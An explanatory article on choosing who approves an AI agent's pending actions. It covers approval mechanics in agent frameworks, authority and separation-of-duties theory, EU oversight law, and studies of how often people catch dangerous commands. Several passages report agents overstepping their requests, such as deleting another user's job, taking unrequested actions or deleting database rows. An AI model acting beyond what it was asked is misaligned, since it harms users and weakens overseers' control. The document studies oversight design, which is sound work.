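# Choosing who approves an AI agent's pending action in enterprise workflows

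## What happens when an agent's action waits for approval, and who can be asked?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by operating other software. Companies use agents to update customer records, send email, issue refunds and change system settings. Some of these actions cost money or are hard to reverse, so a company can make the agent wait for a person to approve or reject a particular action. Engineers call this "human in the loop".

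The approver might be the employee who started the agent, the employee's manager, the person responsible for the data, or a member of a review team who takes the next request. These people know different things about the action and have different rights to decide on it.

A *pending action* is a step that the agent has prepared but may not carry out until a person approves it. The *requester* is the person who gave the agent its task. The *approver* is the person who decides whether the pending action runs. In many products, the requester and approver are the same person.

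### How an action stops and starts again

A language model produces text, which cannot change a database by itself. To let the model act, a developer gives it a list of functions, called tools, with a description of what each one does and which inputs, or arguments, it takes. The model makes a tool call by writing out a function's name and arguments, such as a refund function with a transaction number and an amount, and the program around the model then runs the function. The program can hold the call before running the function, and *Azure Human Approvals* (Bertram, 2026) places the approval at that point.

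Microsoft's *Using function tools with human in the loop approvals*, a tutorial for its Agent Framework (a code library for building agents), demonstrates the process with a toy weather service. The developer marks each function that needs approval. In one version, the agent can look up a city's basic weather freely, but the function for the detailed report is set to always require approval. When the model calls the detailed function, the framework does not run it. The agent's run ends, and the calling program receives a request instead of a final answer. The request contains the function's name and its arguments, in this case the detailed weather function and "Amsterdam".

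The program then has to ask somebody to approve or reject that request and start a new run with the answer attached. The framework runs the function only if the answer is yes, and the model then continues with the result. One instruction can produce several pending actions, as when somebody asks for detailed weather in both Seattle and Portland, so the program must check for outstanding requests after every run until all of them are answered. If the program has no saved session, it must also send back the original question and the approval request, since the new run would otherwise lack the earlier context.

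Because the run ends, the answer can come much later, from someone who was away when the agent proposed the action. *Building AI Agents That Wait For Humans* (Sattiraju, 2026) describes an agent that analyses a fault in a live computer system at 2 AM and can wait until 9 AM for approval, even if the process restarts in between. The approver therefore doesn't have to be at the keyboard when the agent stops, and a company that asks only the person at the keyboard is choosing to do so.

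Software frameworks differ in how a reviewer can respond. Microsoft's tutorial allows only true or false. Laravel, a framework for web applications, gained a similar feature in September 2026, but its reviewers can also refuse with a reason that goes back to the agent, or change the arguments and approve the altered call (Van Johnson, 2026, *Laravel AI SDK Ships a Human-in-the-Loop API for Approving Agent Tool Calls*). For example, a reviewer could lower a refund instead of rejecting it, but would need some idea of the right amount.

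The developer decides what the approver sees. The function's name and arguments are available in every request, but people outside the engineering team often can't understand them, so a developer might show the model's own description of what it is about to do. In *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, Holloran (2026) advises developers to show the arguments instead. This is sound advice, because the arguments determine what the function will do and the model's description may be wrong. It is easy to follow for a weather lookup, but an approver facing a call with thousands of arguments will need some kind of summary, and somebody has to decide what goes in it.

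### Stopping the agent does not settle who answers

The steps above don't determine who approves the action. The Microsoft tutorial makes the agent's caller, the program that started the run, responsible for getting the answer "from the user", without specifying who that user should be. One of its code samples asks whoever is at the terminal to type y or n. Another sets the answer to "true", with a comment reminding the developer to replace it with real input. In both cases the answer returns to the agent in a message labelled as coming from the user, so approval from the requester, approval from the finance director and a hard-coded "true" left in by mistake would all arrive in the same form.

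Microsoft's hosted service for running agents, Foundry, has the same gap. According to Bertram, it has no approver role and no built-in record of approvals, so a company using it must have its own application check who is answering and store what that person saw. If the application accepts a shared access key in place of a personal login, anyone who finds the key can approve a refund. In Bertram's guide, administrators give the approver's account a role called "Foundry User", but this role lets its holder use the service and does not give them authority over refunds.

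Bertram also points out that three teams can each say their agent requires human approval and mean different things. One team has a message card in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, but no workflow is waiting for a response to it. Another has a true-or-false field that the calling software fills in by itself. Only the third team has an approval gate, because its agent stops and resumes when an identified person decides. That team still has to choose the person. A Microsoft training module is meant to teach engineers to route uncertain agent decisions to "appropriate reviewers", but most of the difficulty is in deciding who is appropriate.

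### Two routes in one product

An agent can reach an approver in broadly two ways. *Inline approval* shows a prompt to whoever is using the agent at that moment. *Assigned approval* sends a request to a named person, role or group, who may not be using the agent. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents without much programming, supports both.

Microsoft's roadmap entry *RM570434* (2026) describes the inline design. The person who builds an agent, whom Microsoft calls the maker, can require approval for individual tools, such as those that send email, close support tickets, or process payments. When the agent calls one of these tools, it pauses, and a description of the intended action appears in the channel where people use the agent, such as Teams or Microsoft 365 Copilot. The person there can approve, approve for the session, or deny. The entry, dated 1 September 2026, listed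 the feature as "in development", with general release planned for that month. It is unclear whether Microsoft released it on schedule.

The entry describes the approver only as "a person." In a one-to-one chat, that person is the requester, since nobody else is looking at the screen. Under this design, the maker decides which tools need approval but does not appear to choose the approver, who is determined by where the prompt is shown. The session option presumably lets one approval cover later calls to the same tool, so the requester would be approving actions the agent has not yet proposed.

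Assigned approval uses a step called "request for information", which Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists as a preview feature from November 2025. The step belongs to agent flows, which are fixed sequences of steps laid out by a maker. Microsoft's *Request information from humans in the loop* explains that the maker writes a title and a message, enters the email addresses of one or more reviewers, and adds the questions they must answer. Answers can be text, a number, a date, an email address, or a yes or no. When the flow reaches the step, it pauses, sends the form through Outlook, and resumes once a reviewer submits it. Reviewers don't need access to the environment where the maker built the flow, but they must belong to the company's own Microsoft directory, which rules out an outside accountant, for example.

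If the maker enters several addresses, the flow uses the first response and ignores the rest. Microsoft presents this as a way to improve coverage and response times, which is probably right for collecting a missing repair estimate. For an approval, it also means that whichever assignee responds first makes the decision. Companies that want more than one decision can use multistage approvals, which Microsoft describes as passing a request through several levels of sign-off.

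On the assigned route, the reviewer's answer comes back as a value for later steps to use, so a "no" stops the action only if the maker has built a branch that reads the value and stops. Instead of placing the request step before the risky action, the maker can also give it to an agent as a tool (Microsoft, 2025). In Copilot Studio, an agent runs a tool when it judges the tool relevant (Gomez, 2026), so the agent can ask a reviewer but doesn't have to. A maker who wants to be certain that a reviewer is asked has to place the request ahead of the action in the flow, so that the flow cannot reach the action without it.

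The approver may also have trouble telling who made the request. According to Microsoft's *Human in the loop*, the reference page for the connector that sends these messages, approval details always show the flow's creator, to protect against faked senders. The creator is often someone in IT who built the flow months ago. The approver sees the requester's name only if the creator included it in the message text.

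A harder limit on inline approval is that somebody must be there to give it. In October 2026 Microsoft announced features for agents that belong to the organisation and outlast any one employee's time in a role. *Delegate shared business processes to agents that are more persistent and proactive* (Moore, 2026) describes how these agents can start work from a trigger, without anyone typing an instruction. An approval prompt in a chat window is little use if no human is in the chat. The requester's identity can also be missing. Copilot Studio can now run a company's own check before each tool call and pass it the user's identity, but Gomez notes that the user fields are always empty when nobody has signed in. The check can also refuse a call, but if the check itself fails, the agent goes ahead. Whoever set up the trigger could be considered the requester, but that person may have left the company.

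For such agents, the company has to name the approver beforehand. Microsoft's Copilot Studio does this in a preview feature for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The agent escalates to the person configured in its "human supervision" settings, although the account the agent uses can change who receives the message.

### An invented example: 4,200 customer records

In this invented example, a marketing employee preparing a mailing notices that many customers appear twice in the company's customer database and asks an agent to remove the duplicates. The agent searches the database and proposes a single tool call that would merge 4,200 records, 310 of which are tied to unpaid invoices. The merge tool requires approval, so the agent stops.

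The tool call contains the name of the merge function, a long list of record numbers, and which record to keep in each group. The agent's summary is "Merge 4,200 duplicate customer records." Neither includes the figure 310, which a program would have to look up in the billing data before anyone could read it in the request. A developer could easily add that lookup, but would first have to think of checking invoices.

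As the requester, the employee would see the summary in the same chat window as the original instruction and the agent's progress reports. The summary would match what the employee asked for, and the mailing would be waiting for them to click the approve button. Experiments would have to show how well people judge prompts like this, but nothing in this one gives the employee a reason to think about billing.

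The manager would get an email with the summary, the name of the flow's maker, and perhaps the list of record numbers. It would not include the conversation between the employee and the agent unless the maker had arranged to copy it in, so the manager might have to ask who wanted the action done and why.

The database has a *resource owner*, the person or team responsible for the data or system that the action would change. Here that is the head of customer data. The owner would receive exactly the same email as the manager, but can also open the database, pull up a sample of the 4,200 records and find the invoices. The owner may also know from experience that two records with the same company name are sometimes two branches that pay separately. The request includes none of this information, and nothing in it would prompt the owner to look.

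The last candidate works from an *approval queue*, a shared list of pending actions that any member of a group can pick from. The merge would appear there among refunds, password resets and supplier changes, with the same summary and perhaps the time it arrived. The reviewer who picks it up may never have dealt with the marketing department or used the customer database, and probably has a dozen other items waiting.

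## What does an approver need to know and be allowed to decide?

Whether any of the four candidates could judge the customer-record merge depends partly on what they know and partly on what the company allows them to decide. The difference is clearer in a smaller, invented case. A salesperson asks an agent to settle a customer's complaint about a late delivery, and the agent proposes crediting the customer's account €9,000.

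### Knowledge and authority

The approver of this credit needs to know what the salesperson wanted. The salesperson may have meant a goodwill gesture of a few hundred euros, which would be clear from the conversation with the agent but not from the tool call. The approver also needs to know what the action will do, for example whether the money comes off the next invoice or leaves the bank today, and whether posting the credit also closes the complaint. They also need to know which rules apply. The company may cap credits at €5,000, or the customer's contract may already fix the compensation for a late delivery.

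Approving an action can require both a right over the resource, in this case to change the customer's account, and a right to commit the organisation, in this case to give up €9,000. An accounts clerk may be allowed to edit the ledger but not to give money away, and the reverse may be true of a sales director. Some actions need only one of these rights. Merging duplicate records needs only the first, because it promises nothing to anyone outside the company, while an email promising delivery by Friday needs only the second, because it doesn't change any record.

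An approver who lacks knowledge can often get it by opening the account, reading the contract or phoning the salesperson. But a clerk can't get the authority to spend €9,000 this way. The company has to grant that authority, and access to the software does not imply it.

The approver should also be independent of the requester. Someone who reports to the salesperson, or who shares the commission on the account, has a reason to approve the request whatever the contract's terms. The approver needs time to check the contract, too. Finding the compensation clause might take ten minutes, which is a lot for someone with thirty other requests waiting.

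Few people in a company will meet all of these conditions for a given action. Companies tend to decide who has authority first, because that is easy to write down, and assume that person will find out what they need to know. Economists have studied what happens when the person with authority lacks that knowledge.

### Why an uninformed approver says yes

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over what gets decided. Their mathematical model has a superior with formal authority and a subordinate who makes recommendations. (The paper calls the subordinate the "agent", in the economist's sense of a person who acts for somebody else.)

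A superior and a subordinate can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects all look the same until somebody investigates. The superior's investigation succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate's with probability *e*. An investigation reveals what every project is worth if it succeeds, and nothing if it fails. Either person can raise the odds by working harder, but each further increase takes more effort than the last. A subordinate who has learned the projects' values recommends his own favourite, and the superior then decides.

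Before she subtracts the cost of her own effort, the superior can expect a payoff of

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Here *B* is the profit from the project she would like best. The number *α* (alpha), which is above 0 and at most 1, measures how well the subordinate's interests match hers. If the company carries out his favourite project, she gets *αB* on average. The term *EB* covers cases where she is informed and picks her own favourite. The term (1 − *E*)*eαB* covers cases where she is uninformed, he is informed, and she accepts his recommendation. If neither is informed, nothing happens and the payoff is zero.

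An uninformed superior could reject the recommendation, but she accepts it even though she knows that the subordinate chose the project to suit himself. Accepting gives her *αB* on average, which is more than zero, while doing nothing gives her zero. Picking a project blindly would leave her with less than zero on average, because the model assumes that at least one project is sufficiently bad.

Suppose an approver is informed about 10% of the pending actions that reach her, so *E* = 0.1. A pending action is already a proposal, so *e* can be set to 1. If *B* is €100 and *α* is 0.8, her expected payoff per action is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 100, or €82. She has formal authority over every action, and the company's records would show that a human approved them all, but the proposer has the real authority in 90% of cases.

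The model also shows why a sensible approver might not investigate more. Investigating enough to be informed half the time would raise her payoff from €82 to €90, but the extra work might cost her more than €8. With better proposals, say *α* = 0.95, the same effort would raise her payoff only from €95.50 to €97.50. An approver who stops checking a reliable agent may therefore be acting reasonably, at least until the agent proposes something harmful.

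Having less time makes this worse. In extensions of the model, Aghion and Tirole find that a superior with more subordinates learns less about each one's work, and is more likely to rubber-stamp more urgent decisions. They also note that company directors and outside thesis examiners usually have to accept what they receive if they get involved only when the documents arrive. An approver who first hears of a task through the approval email is in much the same position.

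### Where the model fits an AI agent badly

The biggest problem is that an agent's pending action can easily be worse than no action. In the basic model, the superior always prefers the subordinate's project to no project, which is why she says yes when she knows nothing. Suppose an agent's action saves €50 of work if it is right and costs €20,000 to repair if it is wrong. An approver who can't tell right actions from wrong ones should refuse all such proposals unless fewer than about 1 in 400 are wrong.

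Aghion and Tirole discuss a version of this case in a footnote. If the subordinate can supply evidence the superior can verify, the superior can withhold approval until the evidence rules out the harmful project, even without knowing which project is best. In the merge example, an approver who knew nothing about billing could refuse to decide until the request included a search for unpaid invoices. This is probably the paper's most useful idea for designing approvals, but it works only if the approver, or whoever designed the request, knows which harms to ask about.

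The subordinate in the model also admits when his investigation fails and recommends doing nothing. An AI agent can't be relied on to do this, and one that has misread the data may write a tool call that looks exactly like a correct one. The subordinate's recommendations go wrong because he wants perks, a better career or less work, whereas an agent's are more likely to go wrong because it misunderstood the task. For an agent, the number *α* therefore has to cover error as well as conflicting interests.

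Close checking probably reduces an AI agent's effort less than a human subordinate's. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less effort into investigating. They conclude that companies should overload their managers somewhat, so that subordinates keep their initiative. There is little reason to think that an AI agent searches a database less thoroughly because its approver is well informed, so this argument for overloading the approver mostly does not apply. It might still apply to the requester, who could stop writing careful instructions if somebody else kept overruling the results.

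Aghion and Tirole argue that a superior should keep decisions on matters she knows well from experience, since she is informed without having to investigate. This would favour an approver who already knows the customer accounts over one who has to learn about them for each request. Aghion and Tirole also expect companies to keep a decision away from a division if the decision has large effects on other divisions, which would count against letting marketing alone approve a merge that could disrupt billing.

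### Why the person who knows most may still need a second person

If knowledge were all that mattered, the requester would often be a strong candidate, because nobody else knows as well what the task was for. Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, explain why organisations often want somebody else to approve. They divide a decision into four steps:

- initiation, or coming up with a proposal;
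- ratification, or choosing which proposals go ahead;
- implementation, or carrying them out;
- monitoring, or measuring how people performed and rewarding them accordingly.

Fama and Jensen group initiation and implementation together as "decision management", and ratification and monitoring as "decision control". When a company uses an AI agent, the requester and the agent initiate the action, the approver ratifies it, and the agent implements it. Whoever reviews the results later, if anyone does, is responsible for monitoring.

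Fama and Jensen hypothesise that organisations separate management from control when the people making decisions do not bear most of the financial consequences. A salesperson who wants to calm an angry customer benefits from a €9,000 credit, but the company's owners pay for it. A sole trader who approves the same credit pays for it personally, so has little need for a second opinion on whether it is worth the money. Fama and Jensen therefore consider it efficient to combine the two roles in small organisations where one or a few people have the relevant knowledge and also own the business.

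Separation can leave the approver without knowledge that is hard to pass on. Fama and Jensen call this "specific" knowledge, and in a large organisation it is scattered among people at every level. They therefore expect large organisations to spread the right to approve among people who have the relevant knowledge, instead of sending every decision to the top. For the credit, this suggests an approver who is outside the sale but knows the customer's contract. A senior executive would be independent enough but would have to learn the details first.

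Law and accounting partnerships are an exception. Their teams make most decisions about a client's case or audit without separate approval because only the team knows the client. The partners own the firm and share liability for one another's work, so they have good reason to monitor their colleagues. An ordinary employee with an AI agent also has this local knowledge, but usually isn't liable in the way a partner is.

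The separation applies to each decision, so the same person can propose some actions and approve others. The head of customer data could approve a merge for marketing and then need somebody else to approve one that their own agent proposed. Fama and Jensen's definition rules out only *exclusive* control over both sides of a decision, so a requester's approval could still count alongside another person's. They cite the accounting rule that whoever bills customers should not also receive or record their payments, an example of separation of duties.

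An approver's independence also needs protection. Fama and Jensen expect companies to let only the board dismiss senior managers who sit on it, so that these managers can report on their colleagues without fear of reprisal. An approver whose boss is the requester has no comparable protection.

Fama and Jensen argue from the kinds of organisation that survive in competition, including corporations, partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, and focus mostly on important decisions. They did not measure how many errors a separate approver catches. Their argument is a good case for having a second person approve a €9,000 credit, but a much weaker one for a €40 refund, where that person's time could cost more than the mistakes.

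### What European law expects of a human reviewer

The European Union's AI Act requires companies using a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as the necessary support (Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page). Article 14 requires the system's provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively.

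Competence and training roughly cover knowing what an action will do and which rules apply. "Support" could include time and information, though the article doesn't specify this. It also doesn't mention knowing what the requester wanted or being independent of the requester. The company remains free to organise its own staff, and McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody says exactly who the overseer is. The Act is more specific about some biometric identifications. A presentation published by the Council of Europe quotes the rule that at least two people with competence, training and authority must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control.

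According to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, many teams point to an organisation chart to show that they comply with Article 26(2) and assume this is enough. A chart can show who has formal authority, but not whether that person understood the action or had time to look at it.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which may give more detail on who should do the overseeing.

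Many routine company actions will fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview states that most AI systems pose limited or no risk, and its high-risk examples include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan. Merging duplicate customer records or resetting a password would not normally count as high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would, even with an approver. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines say that human intervention does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

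Data-protection law sets a separate standard for decisions about people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as refusing somebody credit. Guidance reproduced in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), requires a reviewer who has the "authority and competence to change the decision" and considers all the relevant data. If the reviewer routinely applies the software's output without influencing the result, the decision still counts as fully automated. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviewer needs some real authority as well as formal authority.

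The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, says in a paper on human oversight that people often wrongly assume human operators have the authority to decide (EDPS, 2025). The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) writes in a summary of the paper that operators should be able to act independently "without fear of repercussions" and should have all the information they need to evaluate a decision. A later EDPS checklist (2026) allows lighter oversight where the risk to people is lower. Another law firm, DLA Piper, warns that a company's documents may describe a person as "in the loop" while the workflow gives that person little time or information.

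None of these standards depends on who gave the AI system its task. A requester with suitable training, authority and information could apparently meet them while approving their own agent's work, so whether that is wise depends largely on how well people judge actions they themselves requested.

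## How well do people judge their own agent's actions?

*Self-approval* means the requester alone approves what their agent is about to do. This is the default in a one-to-one chat with an inline approval prompt. Much of its appeal is convenience, but the requester also has advantages as an approver.

### What the requester knows

The requester already knows what they meant, while anyone else would have to find out. The requester is also present, so the agent waits seconds instead of hours. They are usually accountable for the task, too. If a mailing goes to the wrong customers, the marketing employee who asked for it will have to explain why.

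Much of the research on how people supervise agents concerns programmers, and it suggests that they use their knowledge of the task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and asked what made them step in while an agent was working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half stepped in because the agent had changed more than they had requested, but only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, two-thirds said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task.

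Software that decides in the requester's place has trouble because it lacks this knowledge. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a second model, called the classifier, decides whether an action may run, so the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports a test on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change does not clearly cover overwriting the project's history, but the person who made the request could have said immediately whether it did.

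### What the requester is likely to miss

Users can't find a mistake in their own intention by comparing the agent's action with it. The marketing employee in the merge example believed that records with the same company name were duplicates. The agent followed an instruction based on this belief, so its tool call looks right to the employee. A colleague who never held the belief might ask whether some of the records were for separate branches.

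Vague instructions cause a similar problem. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to somebody else. A user asked to approve the deletion would have to read the job's name closely to notice anything wrong, because cancelling a job was what they had requested. If the job belonged to somebody else, that person would probably recognise it at a glance. More generally, requesters know their own task better than they know who else depends on the same records or machines.

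The requester also wants the task finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described being "more mindless because I just need to get it done" when in a hurry. Another said that people don't care what commands the AI gives as long as it reaches the end goal. The researchers then gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that made a check fail in front of them, but they often missed faults that passed the checks, often while highly confident. They were judging finished code, not pending actions, but a pending action resembles the harder case because nothing has visibly gone wrong when the prompt appears.

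### Anthropic's test of 1,053 people

An approver's *catch rate* is the share of harmful pending actions that the approver blocks. It is hard to measure in ordinary use because somebody has to know which actions were harmful. Researchers therefore plant harmful actions for the approver to review. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes such a test.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one routine permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

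Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the tester had approved. Testers blocked just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so as a backstop they would have caught about one in twenty of its misses.

Anthropic also studied real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This gives the experiment's result only limited support, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions.

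The experiment has several limits. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the test environment, so they may have been less careful than an employee would be with the company's customer database. They were also approving code commands, which differ from refunds and emails. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result, since it was arguing for fewer prompts in a product it sells and says that teams using auto mode submit about 25% more code changes.

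Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results could mean either that one person in seven is reliably careful or that everyone notices about one danger in seven. The difference matters to a company choosing approvers, because it could pick out the careful people only in the first case.

The study also compared requesters only with software, not with managers, resource owners or reviewers working from a queue. It is good evidence that a requester's approval can be worth very little, but it doesn't show whether any of these other people would have done better with the same prompt.

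Anthropic acted on the results in August by making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October 2026, it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week, with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. This extends the change to people who don't write code, but the published figures come only from Claude Code.

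Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems a business runs on), even though testers in its experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. The testers came across a dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones. Someone who sits down to check a change they know is important may well do much better, but the experiment did not measure this.

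### Repeated prompts make people worse, but they start badly

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. After approving dozens of harmless commands, people have little reason to expect the next one to be different, and reading it carefully still takes effort. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained of having to click something every ten seconds. In their survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved them by default.

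*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats human attention as a budget and compares two hypothetical safeguards for a coding agent. One asks for approval hundreds of times, the other only five. The first is less safe than it looks, because by the three-hundredth prompt its reviewer is clicking out of habit and may approve the one malicious action, while the second reviewer reads each request. Requesters probably have little attention to spare, since they see all of their agent's prompts while also trying to do their jobs.

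Fatigue explains only part of Anthropic's result. If every tester had stayed as alert as the early ones, about 83% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. Cutting the number of prompts would help, but it would not make these testers good approvers.

Developers who review their agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how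 often and how long people had used agents. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show what caused the gap. Still, it gives companies little reason to expect that a training course on agent risks would do much to fix self-approval.

Requesters can also skip the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that skips permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. If a company lets requesters turn off the prompts as well as approve actions, it may soon have no approval at all.

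People do better in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions over a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond the assistant's assigned tasks. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the necessary ones 94.1% of the time.

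Several factors probably explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved. Each participant saw 18 prompts, and more than a third contained something to refuse. Participants could also spot the extra actions by comparing them with the assigned task, a check that requesters are good at. But the harms were milder than those of a destructive command. Only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling, while 88% approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, which many people would welcome.

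Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules for types of action, such as spending money or reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions that came back to them, including 24 of the 56 that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. Participants reported feeling in control under all the designs, so a company can't judge its approval process by asking employees whether they feel in control.

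### Why users reject plans but approve commands

In Anthropic's usage data, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The 97% approval rate for commands is weak evidence of carelessness by itself. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect approver will approve 99.9% of commands. But the same people, using the same product, reject plans 13 times as often as commands, so they are willing to reject things.

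Requesters can judge whether a plan is how they want the work done from what they intended, but many would have to investigate to find out whether a particular piece of code is safe to run on a particular system. Timing probably matters too. The agent usually presents a plan before it has done much work, so refusing it causes little disruption, whereas refusing a command halfway through holds up a task the requester wants finished. Plans are also rarer than commands, so requesters can give each one more attention.

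At the planning stage, a refusal can also reject a whole approach rather than a single action. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users do either. Someone who refuses only one command may soon face another that pursues the same bad idea. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they set limits in advance and planned with the agent, as well as watching it work and reviewing the results. Much of their supervision took place before the agent proposed any particular action.

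In the merge example, this would mean asking the marketing employee a question closer to the decision they can make. "Merge 4,200 duplicate customer records?" is easy to say yes to. "310 of these customers have unpaid invoices. Should they be merged too?" might make the employee realise that they don't know, and that somebody in billing would.

But a high rejection rate does not show that users reject the right plans. Users presumably reject some plans because they want a small change or as a matter of taste, and Anthropic does not report how many rejected plans would have caused harm. Researchers need to know which plans are bad to test whether people can tell them from good ones.

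### Can people tell a good plan from a bad one?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than today's. The agent handled six everyday tasks in a simulation: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. It wrote a plan for each task, then carried it out step by step. The researchers chose the tasks so that the agent's initial plan was flawed in three and sound in three.

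The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could edit the plan, one could check each step before it ran, one could do both, and one could do neither. Checking a step meant approving it, sending feedback or specifying a different action. Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. They earned a small bonus for good plans and correct results.

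Most participants trusted the flawed plans. In the two groups that could not edit plans, 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the group and the task. Between 81% and 97% trusted the sound plans. Participants who could edit the plans were no better at telling which ones deserved trust. He et al. suggest that the plans were convincing because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the task required.

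Some of the flaws were technical. The currency plan put two exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so one exchange never took place. Nobody got a correct result on this task without editing, and 10% to 13% did with editing. Editing also made results worse on the alarm task, where the original plan was already sound. The success rate there was 89% to 95% for people who left the plan alone and 75% to 82% for people who could change it.

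Checking each step clearly helped in one task, the Japan trip, where the plan was sound but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Among participants who could not edit the plan, letting them check the steps raised the share of correct results from 6% to 23%. But across all six tasks, participants who checked every step got correct results 53% of the time on average, compared with 54% for those who checked nothing.

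This is fairly close to self-approval, since one person supervised an agent from the instruction to the result. It suggests that adding a person does not improve outcomes by itself, and that the person helps most when an action conflicts with something they explicitly wanted. It is also a reason to be less optimistic about the fact that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, because a requester can read a plan, sincerely approve it and still be wrong.

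Unlike real requesters, the participants in the study by He and colleagues received their tasks from the researchers, so they had made no mistakes of their own to overlook, and they knew the purpose of each task only from reading about it. A real requester would probably be better at noticing an unsuitable itinerary and worse at noticing an error in their own instruction. Nobody else approved the same plans, so the results don't show whether a colleague would have done better.

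### When the requester wants the wrong thing

The requesters discussed so far have been careless or mistaken, but not dishonest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines people who could profit if a machine lied.

In the first study, 597 people saw ten die rolls on a screen. They earned one US cent for each point reported, so reporting a six for every roll paid the most. Some reported the rolls themselves, and 95% of them were honest. The rest had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they gave it instructions:

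- about 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each roll, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2";
- about 50% were honest when they chose example data for the program to learn from;
- about 15% were honest when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and the results among those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues' explanation is that cheating feels less wrong to someone who never has to spell out the lie. The 15% figure probably overstates the effect somewhat, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it to the middle without much thought counted as a partial cheat.

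Like the dial, an employee's instruction to an AI agent often sets a goal and leaves the method open, as in "Get this customer to renew." In a later study, participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language. By their own account, about a quarter asked for some cheating, about the same share as with written rules. They did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people, though participants in a similar experiment about declaring income for tax asked for slightly more from machines.

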